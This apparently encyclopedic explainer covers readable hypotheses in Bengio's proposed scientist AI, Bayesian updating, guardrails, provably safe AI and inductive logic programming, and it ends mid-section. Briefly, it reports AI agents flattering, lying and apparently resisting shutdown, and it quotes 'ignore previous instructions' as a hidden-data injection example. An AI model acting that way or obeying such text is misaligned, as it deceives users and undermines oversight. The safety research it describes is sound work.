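# Human-readable hypotheses in a scientist AI: theories stated in logic or natural language

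## What is a scientist AI, and what makes a hypothesis readable?

A scientist AI is a proposed artificial-intelligence system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, and has no goals of its own. It is modelled on a theoretical scientist, who works out how the world behaves and leaves acting on it to others. The fullest early account is in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues. They leave out goals because of how developers train today's leading models. A model first learns to imitate writing by humans, who had goals, and then trial and error (reinforcement learning) makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces flattery and apparent self-preservation to these steps, since raters often score agreeable text above true text, and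 staying in operation helps with almost any objective. Bengio and colleagues argue that humans risk losing control of an AI system only if it combines intelligence, the means to act and goals. A scientist AI would have intelligence, very few means to act and no goals. Its training would reward accurate probabilities about a fixed body of data and ignore the effects of its answers on the world.

That last condition matters because a forecaster who can also act can make a prediction come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup player who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind the proposal, founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build the system. No scientist AI exists yet. Canada and Germany announced up to CAD 300 million for the work in September 2026, according to LawZero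 (2026). The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine article.

In *AI Scientists*, an early blog post, Bengio thought it might be possible to make a scientist AI express its theories in language that people understand, including scientific jargon, mathematics and programming languages as well as ordinary prose. People could then inspect what the system had concluded about the world. How useful this would be depends on what a hypothesis is, how it affects an answer, and what "readable" means.

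### Hypotheses and their probabilities

A statement is a sentence, formula or piece of code that asserts something true or false about the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal paper on the design, treats "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as a valid statement, although nobody yet knows whether it is true. It excludes "Hello!" and "Red is the best color". Adding context can turn such cases into valid statements, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", which is either true or false. Given a valid statement, the system would return a probability, which in LawZero's illustration is 0.05 for the rain in Montreal. A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of the data, and a theory is a hypothesis made of several statements meant to hold together.

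Suppose a fern wilted within a week, although its owner watered it daily. It stood on a windowsill with direct sun and a cold draught. The owner considers three hypotheses: the ferns in her house wilt from dry soil, from direct sun, or from draughts. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of these is true. Also assume that a fern exposed to the true cause wilts in a given week with probability 0.4, and that any other fern wilts with probability 0.1, from pests or old age.

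Each hypothesis starts with a prior, which is its weight before the data. The owner gives dry soil 0.5, because it is the usual cause, and gives sun 0.3 and draughts 0.2. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. It is only 0.1 for dry soil, since she had watered the fern, and 0.4 for both sun and draughts, since the windowsill was sunny and draughty. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives three products that add up to 0.25. Dividing each product by 0.25 gives the posterior, which is the weight of the hypothesis after the data.

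| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Direct sun | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Draughts | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

This is Bayes' rule. With *h* for a hypothesis and *D* for the data, and with the sum running over every hypothesis *h′* under consideration, it reads:

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*h*) P(*D* | *h*) / Σ P(*h′*) P(*D* | *h′*)

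Dry soil has gone from the most probable explanation to the least. The odds of sun against draughts are still three to two, because the week's evidence was equally probable under both.

Now the owner wants to move a watered fern to a dark, draughty hallway. If draughts are the cause, it will wilt within the week with probability 0.4, and under either of the other hypotheses with probability 0.1. To predict the risk, she weights each probability by the posterior of its hypothesis and adds them up: 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.48 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.196. If she trusted only the leading hypothesis, sun, she would put the risk at 0.1, about half as much. Bengio and colleagues build a safety argument on this difference. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, they want the system to report the averaged probability of harm. They argue that ordinary training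 methods allow a network to settle on one explanation and be confidently wrong.

The owner never observes what made the fern wilt. The cause is a latent variable, a quantity or fact that nobody has observed and that can only be inferred. A scientist AI would deal with latent variables constantly, because most of its data would be things people wrote. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. The system would observe what was written, but whether a written claim is true is latent, and the system would have to estimate it from all the other evidence.

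With three hypotheses the sums fit on the back of an envelope. With every theory that somebody could write down, nobody can finish them. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a small question runs into this. The probability that grass is wet given rain is easy to state, whereas the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over snow, sleet, sprinklers and whatever else might have wetted it. They therefore propose to train a neural network to approximate the result. (They also give shorter theories a higher prior, a choice with difficulties of its own.)

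Recent evidence suggests that networks can do the arithmetic on a small scale. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested language models in two settings against exact Bayesian answers. Without a reasoning step, the models violated Bayes' rule and performed worse as a result. With reasoning, they came close to the exact posterior wherever a formula gives one, and they stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. Where no formula exists, they needed to run code. The scientific record contains far more than ten pieces of evidence, and even a correct update is only as good as the hypotheses that go into it.

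### One regularity in three forms

The hypothesis about sun can take the form of a sentence: "Ferns in this house wilt when they stand in direct sun." It can also take the form of a logical rule:

wilts(X) ← fern(X), in_direct_sun(X)

In words, X wilts if X is a fern and X stands in direct sun. Finally, a very small neural network can store the hypothesis as a list of weights, (−2.2, 0, 1.8, 0). The network has three inputs, for dry soil, sun and draught, each either 0 or 1. It starts from −2.2, adds the weight of every input that equals 1, and uses the logistic function to turn the total into a probability. The probability is 0.1 without sun (a total of −2.2) and 0.4 with sun (a total of −0.4).

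These forms differ slightly in content. Here the weights are the hardest to read but also the most precise, because they encode both probabilities exactly. The sentence doesn't specify how often ferns in the sun wilt, and the rule, taken strictly, implies that they always do.

The sentence is the easiest to read. The owner can dispute it at once if, for example, her kitchen fern gets sun all day and thrives. She can also see how to test it, by putting a watered fern in a sunny place without a draught. If that fern wilts too, applying Bayes' rule again, with the old posteriors as the new priors, gives probabilities of 0.08 for dry soil, 0.79 for sun and 0.13 for draughts. It is harder to work out exactly what the sentence predicts. Two careful readers could disagree about whether sun through a net curtain counts as direct, and so make different predictions.

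To read the rule, a person has to know the notation and what in_direct_sun stands for, but a program can trace the rule's consequences mechanically. Given a second rule, that anything on the south windowsill is in direct sun, and the fact that a certain fern stands there, the program derives that this fern will wilt and can print each step. A single healthy fern in direct sun refutes the rule as written.

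A patient person could still read the four weights, because each has a label and there are only four. In a large network, most weights connect internal units that nobody has named, and there may be billions of them. Swapping two internal units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of numbers but not the network's behaviour, so a number's position in the list means nothing by itself. Information held this way, as numbers in a neural network that a person cannot read off directly, is called an opaque representation. A person can still test the network by giving it inputs and comparing its outputs with what happens, and can even follow every multiplication, but no single number is a claim about ferns that she could contradict. If the network is wrong, its developers can retrain it, but they have no easy way to tell what else the retraining will change.

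Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neural network weights "are not interpretable by default", but they note that networks generalise extremely well to data like those they trained on, and they would still use them. They draw a comparison with Go, where nine rules, about a page of code, determine which moves are legal, but playing well takes a large neural network. A scientist AI would similarly combine theories that a person can read with a network that uses them to answer questions.

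Some real systems already rely partly on natural-language sentences. Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, built classifiers whose criteria are written entirely in natural language, which a language model repeatedly revises in light of explanations. On five of six datasets, the classifiers became more accurate than seven established explainable methods. Anyone can read the criteria, but a second language model, itself a large opaque network, applies them to each case, so reading them is not enough to predict what the classifier will do with a borderline example.

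### Four properties that "readable" merges

LawZero describes the predictions of its scientist AI as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". These words, like "readable", cover four properties: a person can parse the statement, the person and the machine interpret it the same way, the machine's answer depends on it, and a person can check it in reasonable time. A system may have only some of these properties. Later sections discuss them in turn, starting with how a program can learn and write down statements that a person can parse.

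To parse a statement is to know what would make it true or false. Neither correct grammar nor logical form guarantees this. "Red is the best color" is grammatical, but it is unclear what would make it true or false. Similarly, a program may learn a rule containing a condition that it introduced and labelled p17, and a reader can follow the rule's logic without knowing what the rule is about.

A system and its reader can understand the same clear sentence differently. Suppose a system learned about sunlight from photographs in which every sunny windowsill had a white frame. Its phrase "in direct sun" might then track white frames instead of sunlight. The owner and the system would agree about every house in the photographs but disagree about a sunny sill with a brown frame, and she could not tell this from the sentence. Bengio and colleagues assume that a fully trained system would cover the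 intended readings of its statements. They argue informally that the same words have to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions across a great many sources, so a deviant meaning should make the system less accurate somewhere. They accept that competence with language does not guarantee the intended meaning, and they recommend stress tests on any system that is built.

A statement can be readable without affecting the system's answer. A system could print "the fern is in direct sun" beside a forecast that it computed from something else. An answer can also depend on something unreadable, as a neural network's output depends on its weights. The system in the 2026 design can either return the neural network's estimate directly or generate explanatory statements, have the network judge how probable they are, and build the answer from those judgements. The stated reasons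 affect the answer only in the second case. Fornasiere and colleagues intend predictions to pass through a causal model that people can inspect, which would make goals harder to hide. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious and allow that the network might hold beliefs that are never put into words. In the 2025 proposal, quick answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", like a physicist's instant sense of how water will flow.

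Checking also takes time. A person might understand each of ten thousand rules about houseplants without ever establishing whether the whole collection is right, and testing even the single claim about sun takes a spare fern and a week. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want explanations in summary form, with the option of asking for more detail on any part. Good summaries may not be enough. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn learned logic programs into plain language. The explanations fell short of a demanding standard, which requires a system to teach people what it has learned well enough to improve their own measured performance.

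## What do the scientist AI proposals want written down, and why?

In the earliest version of the idea, from May 2023, Bengio wanted readable theories mainly so that people could use them. He described two neural networks. The first, which he called the AI Scientist, would generate theories one at a time, producing more probable ones more often, and each theory would include explanations for the observations in the dataset. The second would learn to answer questions, trained only by the first. He imagined that the theories would come in pieces comparable to scientific papers and might help with disease or climate change. He thought the first network was safer, because someone could ask the second how to reach a goal and then carry out the answer.

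Bengio's later post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, added a safety reason. It proposed that an AI system reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. This rule works only if the system has the relevant hypothesis. A network that approximates the posterior can go wrong in three ways. It may include false hypotheses, which makes the system more cautious than necessary. It may give the right hypotheses slightly wrong probabilities, which developers can estimate and allow for with a margin. Or it may miss a plausible hypothesis. This last error is the dangerous one and the hardest to notice, because a network that gives a hypothesis almost no probability will almost never generate it, and nothing in the output shows that it is missing.

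Readable hypotheses would make the gap smaller. If a program can translate human theories into the system's own language, developers can give the system every theory in the scientific literature as a candidate, and the data will eliminate the bad ones. The system could then miss only "theories that humans also miss". To encourage readable hypotheses, Bengio suggested a training penalty for whatever is lost when a program translates a hypothesis into natural language and back, or a human theory into the system's language and back. As a fallback, he would accept theories in which only the concepts are readable. Some approximations in chemistry are already like this. They are purely numerical fits, but they connect quantities that have names and definitions.

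The penalty doesn't quite measure what he wants, because it tests only whether the converter can recover a hypothesis after the round trip. A converter that gave ordinary words private meanings would recover it perfectly, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a person would understand the intermediate sentence.

### A world model and an inference machine

In the February 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues combined the two networks into one system. The world model takes observations and generates theories, weighted by their posterior probability. The inference machine takes a query (X, Y) and returns the probability of the answer Y given the question X and its context. It keeps no memory between queries.

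Theories and queries must both consist of logical statements, in natural language or in a formal language. A statement is logical in this sense if it is either true or false, so both a formula and a sentence like "The freezer warmed above zero overnight" qualify. The statements in a theory form a causal model, a graph that links each statement to its direct causes. Because the graph records causes, a user could ask about situations that never happened, such as whether the ice cream would have melted if the power had stayed on.

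Explicit theories are also useful for training. A theory, like the rules of Go, is much shorter than a network that can apply it well, so a system could learn the theory from less data. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training the inference machine on artificial examples sampled from the world model. Each example lists some relevant statements, their truth values and which of them cause which. The examples could include dangerous situations that rarely occur in real data.

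Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has done best in games and simulators, where programmers know the rules in advance, and has generally done worse where a system had to learn the rules. Researchers had tried the methods for learning a posterior over theories only within single domains, on theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models. As a more modest first step, Bengio and colleagues planned to train an existing leading model further to generate explanatory hypotheses, and to use it to check whether requests to other AI systems could cause harm.

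### Probabilities of events and probabilities of wordings

One reason to insist on statements, and not just on text, is that a probability can then measure how likely a claim is to be true, rather than how likely a particular wording is to appear. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. "The ice cream melted overnight" and "By morning the ice cream had melted" report the same event, so the model has to divide probability among these and all other wordings. Each additional word can only lower the probability of the whole sequence, however certain its content. Even common knowledge can get a low probability, because people seldom write that ice cream is colder than soup.

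A system that works with statements would give "The ice cream melted overnight" one number, the probability that it happened. A paraphrase should get the same number, because it is true in the same circumstances. The system can also combine the numbers along an argument, by multiplying the probability of each step given the steps before it. Take an argument in three steps:

1. The power failed overnight (0.9).
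2. The freezer warmed above zero, given that the power failed (0.8).
3. The ice cream melted, given that the power failed and the freezer warmed (0.95).

The probability that all three statements are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. Multiplying the probabilities of the words instead would give the probability that somebody writes this particular argument, which would be tiny, and we would learn nothing from it about the freezer.

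The probability that the ice cream melted can be higher than 0.684, because it may have melted for another reason, such as somebody leaving the freezer door open. Steps 1 and 2 are both true with probability 0.72, so at least one of them is false with probability 0.28. If the ice cream melts with probability 0.1 in that case, the total probability that it melted is 0.684 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.712.

Adding a detail to an explanation, such as that a storm brought down a power line, can never raise the probability that every step is true, although it may make the conclusion easier to believe. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed measuring an explanation's internal coherence by the joint probability of its statements. On that measure a long, careful explanation tends to score lower than a short one, so scores would be hard to compare between explanations of different lengths.

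### Why the theories might come out readable

A theory can be written as statements that people can't follow, but Bengio and colleagues give four arguments for expecting readable theories.

The proposals begin with an analogy to human science. A scientist AI would prefer short theories, because of its prior, and theories that take little computation to use, because its computing power is limited and it can't tell how well a theory fits the data without working out what the theory predicts. Quantum physics describes molecules compactly, but nobody can solve its equations for a large molecule, so chemists use approximations that apply more narrowly and take less calculation. Biologists do the same at a larger scale. Under the same pressures, a scientist AI should arrive at several theories for different domains, each made of a few causes and useful abstractions, as human scientists have. This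 is a reason to expect theories of a familiar shape, but a weaker reason to expect familiar concepts, since a short theory can rely on an abstraction no person has used.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that readable theories can predict well. Existing scientific theories are in human language and explain a great deal when people combine them with tools such as simulators. In a scientist AI, the inference machine would serve the same purpose as those tools. Explanations might even make the network's predictions more coherent. As evidence, Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and o3, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

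Their third argument concerns fields where scientists have no good theory and simply fit a large network to the data. The world model could instead break the problem into a graph of small mechanisms, each involving a few variables, though some might contain a complicated numerical formula. A person would find this graph easier to read than a single large network, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to predict as well or better. As a last resort, a theory could just list the parameters of a specialised predictor, which they expect to be rare because such a list is long and the prior penalises length. But if some part of the world has no compact explanation, a long list of parameters may be the best theory available.

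The last argument is about getting honest answers, and it would hold even if the theories were hard to follow. A network that learns directly from text learns what people write, which includes errors and lies. The problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about the world, even where this differs from what people would say, is called eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues approach it by separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true", the same distinction as in the Ptolemy example. The system would treat X as one possible cause of the writing, alongside others such as the author's intentions, and estimate the probability that X is true. A user could then ask whether X is true, rather than what people tend to say about it.

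Most of the support for these arguments comes from analogies with human science and from research on related methods. The fourth argument mattered most for the next version of the design, which required claims to be separated from facts in every item of training data.

### Statements, queries and causal models in the 2026 design

Bengio and colleagues set out a formal version in 2026. It starts from a possibly infinite list of valid statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Each statement *s* has a "statement-variable" *v*ₛ, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The statement serves as the variable's name, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the variable stands for, as they would with a unit inside a neural network. This doesn't guarantee that the system uses the name in its ordinary sense.

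The query language combines these variables with "not" and "and". These can also express "or", because "A or B" means that A and B are not both false. A query is again a pair, now (*x*, *y*), and its answer is the probability that *y* is true if *x* is true. For example, *x* could be "The power failed overnight, and nobody opened the freezer" and *y* could be "The ice cream melted". The language also has statements about the answers that the system releases, so a user can ask what would happen if the system published a certain price forecast and the market reacted to it.

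The query language does not build in the logical relations between statements. "Every fern in the house wilted" implies "The kitchen fern wilted", but formally these are two separate variables. The system has to learn from data that the first can't be true while the second is false. In return, people can enter anything they can state as a sentence, without translating it into a stricter notation.

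Theories appear as causal models, which give each variable an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. Whether the ice cream melted, for example, might depend on whether the freezer warmed and on chance. Nobody could write out an equation for every possible statement, so Bengio and colleagues treat a causal model as a program that takes a variable's name and returns its equation. The program also counts as the statement that all of its equations hold, so it has a truth value and a posterior probability.

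Several such programs can be true at once. Two programs with different code may describe the same mechanisms, and the system has to learn to recognise this. Some differences can't be settled. For example, a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds fits exactly as well as one in which pounds determine kilograms. The scheme is accurate only if at least one program in the collection is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model, but a correct program could still be far too long for anyone to read.

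### Claims and facts in the training data

Before training, a separate process would sort the raw data into two kinds of record, a step Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and the time. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation, including a published scientific theory, counts as a communication act. The first row of the following table shows a factual observation, and the rest show communication acts.

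| Source | What the record asserts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A proven theorem | The theorem is true | Nothing, unless the record is mistaken |
| A passage in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ | In 2025 the society claimed that the Earth accelerates upward | Whether the Earth accelerates upward |
| A greeting, "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Nothing, since a greeting is neither true nor false |
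| The sentence "torture is wrong" | A certain person said that torture is wrong | Whether the sentence has a truth value, which philosophers dispute |

The design doesn't take a side in the philosophical dispute, because everyone can agree that the person said it. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system would find moral truths if there are any.

Claims still count as evidence. Suppose the system initially gives probability 0.3 to the statement that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and that a medical author would assert this with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one author asserts it, Bayes' rule gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. After a second author asserts it independently, the probability rises to about 0.79. If the second author merely copied the first, it should stay at 0.56. A record of who said what, and when,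 helps the system distinguish these cases. With only the bare sentences, it would count a thousand copies of a false claim as a thousand pieces of evidence.

The same labelling could protect the system from instructions hidden in its data. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the words are recorded as something the page contained, so the system has no instruction to obey. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give only partial protection, since an attacker might corrupt a large part of the data or the labelling process.

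The labels need to be right because the system treats every record as certain. If the process labelled a false claim as a fact, the system would have to make its other probabilities fit that claim. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors of this kind may occur, and they suggest checks on data quality and more caution where the stakes are high. They specify what the labelling process must achieve and leave the algorithm for later.

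Another difficulty is that outside mathematics and the formal sciences, most of what people have written consists of claims, so a system might have little practice in judging plain statements of fact about, say, history or politics. The design therefore requires the system to consider X itself as a latent statement whenever a query involves somebody's claim that X. The system would then learn about X indirectly, by how well the truth of X helps explain who asserted it and who denied it. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the data more compactly than claims alone, because one fact about a drug can explain what hundreds of people wrote about it. They say developers would have to test this assumption, for example by asking about the same statement both as a claim and as a fact and comparing the answers.

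### How the system would answer a question

Two learned components would produce the answers. The Predictor is a neural network that takes a query and estimates its posterior probability. Its training objective would reach zero only if every answer matched the exact posterior. The plan is to train it from scratch rather than from an existing language model. The Explainer is a generative model that proposes latent statements relevant to the query, sometimes arranged in a chain or a graph. Only the Predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true.

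The ice cream can show how the two would work together. Suppose the only information is a message from a neighbour, who wrote that the power had failed overnight, and the question is whether the ice cream melted. The Predictor could answer at once with a single number, which Bengio and colleagues compare to human intuition, fast but sometimes incoherent. With the Explainer, the answer would take several steps:

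1. The Explainer proposes "The power failed overnight", which it must include because the neighbour claimed it. It also proposes "The freezer warmed above zero".
2. The Predictor gives the power failure a probability of 0.9, in view of the message. The system draws a truth value at random with that probability, so the statement comes out true in about nine draws out of ten.
3. Given that value, the Predictor gives a probability for the second statement, and the system draws again. If the power failed, the probability is 0.8.
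4. Given both values, the Predictor gives the probability that the ice cream melted. As in the earlier calculation, this is 0.95 if both statements are true and 0.1 otherwise.
5. The system repeats the process with new draws, and if need be with other proposed statements, and averages the results. With these two statements, the average approaches 0.712.

Along with the number, the system can return the statements it used, which Bengio and colleagues call an explanation trace. If asked whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the system could return a proof sketch as the trace, and a good sketch might justify much more confidence than a direct guess, which comes without a trace.

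The direct answer and the averaged answer should agree. By the law of total probability, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how probable each case is. If the Predictor gave 0.5 directly and 0.712 on average, a user could change the answer by choosing how to ask. Training would penalise such inconsistencies, so a well-trained Predictor should have few of them. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether the two answers agree in leading language models, which have had no training of this kind. It also notes earlier findings that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

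### What changed between the two papers

The most important change for a reader is that no component of the 2026 system has the task of writing out theories. In 2025, one component had the task of generating them, and a person could in principle have asked to see them. In 2026, theories are part of the mathematical definition of the correct answer, which is the answer someone would get by weighing every causal model against the data. The Predictor aims at that answer, and a user sees the few statements that the Explainer found relevant to one question. These are much easier to read than a complete theory of the world, but reading many of them would not show whether they all come from one consistent picture of it.

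The training data also changed. The 2025 inference machine could learn largely from artificial examples generated by the world model, whereas the 2026 Predictor learns from labelled records and the latent statements that help explain them. The 2025 system had to work out the difference between "someone wrote X" and "X is true", but in the 2026 version each record is marked as one or the other before training starts.

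Bengio and colleagues report no trained system in their 2026 paper and leave empirical tests for future work. LawZero (2026) reports that in July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources that will be essential for training and evaluating core components of the scientist AI at scale, so the project is still building its components.

### Proposals that ask for proofs

Other researchers have a stricter purpose. They want parts of an AI system in explicit form so that a machine can check a guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a family of such approaches by three components. A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves. A safety specification sets out what must or must not happen. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee is quantitative, such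 as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

This world model has a narrower task than a scientist AI's. It must cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but not the whole world, and where possible it should err on the side of assuming too many dangers. The right level of detail depends on how people will use the system. The definition also allows a distribution over several world models, so weighted theories from a scientist AI could fill the role. Bengio made a similar connection in his post on a cautious scientist AI. A search that finds no plausible hypothesis predicting harm is somewhat reassuring, but he thought it would be better if a neural network could prove that none exists. He named Dalrymple as a collaborator who planned to explore this.

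Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that the only path to guaranteed safe, controlled AI of human-level generality is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. They propose that people write the requirements and that an AI system be made to prove that each action it recommends is safe, even if nobody understands how the system works. The system's own theories can be opaque, but the requirement, the formal model of the world, and the proof must be explicit. Tegmark and Omohundro expect progress in automated theorem proving to make such proofs increasingly routine.

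Their approach depends on the claim that physical, digital and even social systems can be modelled precisely in formal terms. This is most plausible for digital systems, whose behaviour engineers have specified in detail. For a society or a human body, a proof holds only for the model, and if the model leaves out the mechanism that causes the harm, an action can be dangerous despite a flawless proof. A scientist AI would instead assign probabilities to competing models, which gives up certainty but lets a doubtful theory count as a warning.

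The 2026 scientist AI design also needs a written specification. The designers describe a harmful event H as a statement in the query language, and a guardrail compares the probability of H if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system stays silent. The comparison is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that H occurs to the probability that it doesn't. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, and the system withholds the answer if the designers set a lower limit. The guardrail could spread its probability over several readings of the designers' words and become cautious if some plausible reading involved harm, whereas a verifier needs a specification with one exact meaning.

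Choosing the words remains difficult under either approach. Bengio and colleagues note that a description of harm with no loopholes that a powerful system could find would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own description can be imperfect because the Predictor's training gives it no incentive to look for loopholes. An untrustworthy AI system whose actions are checked by the guardrail might well have that incentive, and they leave the safety of such arrangements for later work.

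## How can a program learn logical rules from examples?

Both scientist AI designs use a neural network to generate hypotheses. Inductive logic programming (ILP), an older branch of machine learning, instead uses a program that searches step by step for hypotheses written as logical rules from the start. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, according to *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020). Cropper and Dumančić argue that people can easily read such rules because logic resembles natural language, which suits scientists who want to understand a result as well as use it. Some ILP hypotheses have been tested in the laboratory, so the field's record is a good guide to what readable theories found by a machine can achieve, and to how much people have to supply first.

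### The task

A rule, or clause, has a head and a body, and the head is true if all the conditions in the body are true. In the fern rule, wilts(X) is the head, and fern(X) and in_direct_sun(X) form the body. An ILP learner starts with three sets of statements:

- Background knowledge, *B*: facts and rules that the learner takes as given.
- Positive examples, *E*⁺: statements that should follow from the learned rules.
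- Negative examples, *E*⁻: statements that should not follow from them.

The learner looks for a hypothesis *H*, a set of rules, that meets two conditions:

*B* ∧ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁺ (completeness)

*B* ∧ *H* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁻ (consistency)

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if everything on the left is true, the statement on the right must be true. The fern owner's evidence moved probability from one hypothesis to another, but here a hypothesis either passes or fails. ILP systems usually treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it, so nobody has to list all the people who are not Ada's children.

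The user decides which relations may appear in the rules and how long the rules may be. These choices define the hypothesis space, the set of theories the learner can express.

### Learning "grandparent" by hand

Suppose that Ada is a parent of Ben, Ben is a parent of Cleo, and Cleo is a parent of Eli. The background knowledge consists of these three facts. The positive examples are that Ada is a grandparent of Cleo and that Ben is a grandparent of Eli. The negative examples are that Ada is a grandparent of Ben and that Ada is a grandparent of Eli. A learner might try four rules, in which capital letters stand for any person:

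| Candidate rule | Ada–Cleo (should follow) | Ben–Eli (should follow) | Ada–Ben (should not) | Ada–Eli (should not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), parent(Y,W) | yes | no | no | no |
| grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Y) | no | no | yes | no |
| grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y) | yes | yes | no | no |

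The top rule is too general because it makes anyone with a child a grandparent of everybody. Adding a second rule would not help, since more rules can only add conclusions and the wrong ones would remain. The learner can therefore discard every theory that contains this rule without testing them. It has to keep the versions of the rule with extra conditions, because one of those is correct.

The next rule also requires the grandchild to have a child. Eli has none, so the rule misses him and is too specific. Extra conditions would make it narrower, so the learner can discard every version that adds conditions. But the learner has to keep theories that combine this rule with another, because the other rule might cover childless grandchildren.

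The third rule confuses grandparents with parents. It misses positive examples and accepts negative ones, so the learner can discard its narrower versions as well as the theories that contain it. The last rule fits all the examples.

### Learning from failures

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, turned this reasoning into a system called Popper, after the philosopher Karl Popper and his idea that evidence can falsify a theory. The system repeatedly generates a hypothesis that satisfies all the constraints so far, tests it on the examples, and, if it fails, turns the failure into new constraints.

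Popper decides which hypotheses a failure eliminates by comparing how the rules are written. One rule subsumes another if its variables can be consistently replaced so that all its parts appear in the other. For example, grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z) subsumes the correct rule, which has the same head and condition plus one more condition. A rule entails every rule it subsumes, but it can also entail rules it doesn't subsume. Popper may therefore fail to prune some hypotheses that it could rule out, but Cropper and Morel prove that pruning generalisations and specialisations in this way never removes a correct solution.

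In one example, Popper learns a program that finds the last element of a list, starting with eight candidates. The first program it tests picks the first element. This is right for none of the positive examples, so Popper also rules out two narrower programs. The next program picks the second element and wrongly accepts "m" as the last letter of "emma", so Popper rules it out along with two programs that contain it. The third program tested, which reverses the list and takes its first element, succeeds.

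Bengio worried that a neural network might miss a plausible hypothesis without any sign of it in the output. A search of this kind has an advantage here for a cautious scientist AI, because if Popper runs out of hypotheses, no theory in the given space fits the examples. This guarantee covers only the relations and rule lengths that the user allowed. Popper also stops at the first solution, which is guaranteed to be as short as any other, whereas a cautious system would need to know about the other theories that fit.

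*Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) extends the method by finding which part of a failed program caused the failure. The learner can then also rule out any other program that would fail because of the same part. In the paper's experiments, this could drastically reduce learning times.

### Inverse entailment, recursion and invented relations

Muggleton's system Progol works backwards from an example, using a method called inverse entailment. If *B* and *H* together entail an example, then *B* and the negation of the example together entail the negation of *H*. A program can therefore deduce the most specific rule that would explain the example, called the bottom clause. For Ada and Cleo, this is the second rule in the table, which records every parent relation in the family with variables in place of names. The learner then needs to consider only rules at least as general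 as this one. Keeping or dropping each of its three conditions gives eight rules to try, and dropping the last condition gives the correct rule. Progol then repeats the process for examples that its rules don't yet cover. Cropper and Morel object that systems that build a theory one rule at a time tend to learn overly specific theories.

A recursive rule refers to itself, which lets a short theory cover cases of any length. Two rules are enough to define an ancestor:

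ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Y)

ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y)

In words, your parents are your ancestors, and so is any parent of an ancestor of yours. Without recursion, the learner would need a separate rule for each number of generations, and its rules wouldn't cover generations beyond those in its examples. Learning the rules one at a time is difficult because the second rule can't derive any ancestors without the first. Popper avoids this problem by testing whole programs. Cropper and Dumančić describe a case in which an ILP system could learn quicksort, a standard sorting method, from two correctly sorted lists and two incorrectly sorted ones. The learned program would sort lists of any length.

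Predicate invention means that the learner introduces a relation that nobody gave it. Suppose the background knowledge mentions only mothers and fathers. Defining a grandparent then takes four rules, one for each combination, such as a mother's father. With an invented relation, which the program might label p1, three shorter rules are enough:

p1(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)

p1(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)

grandparent(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)

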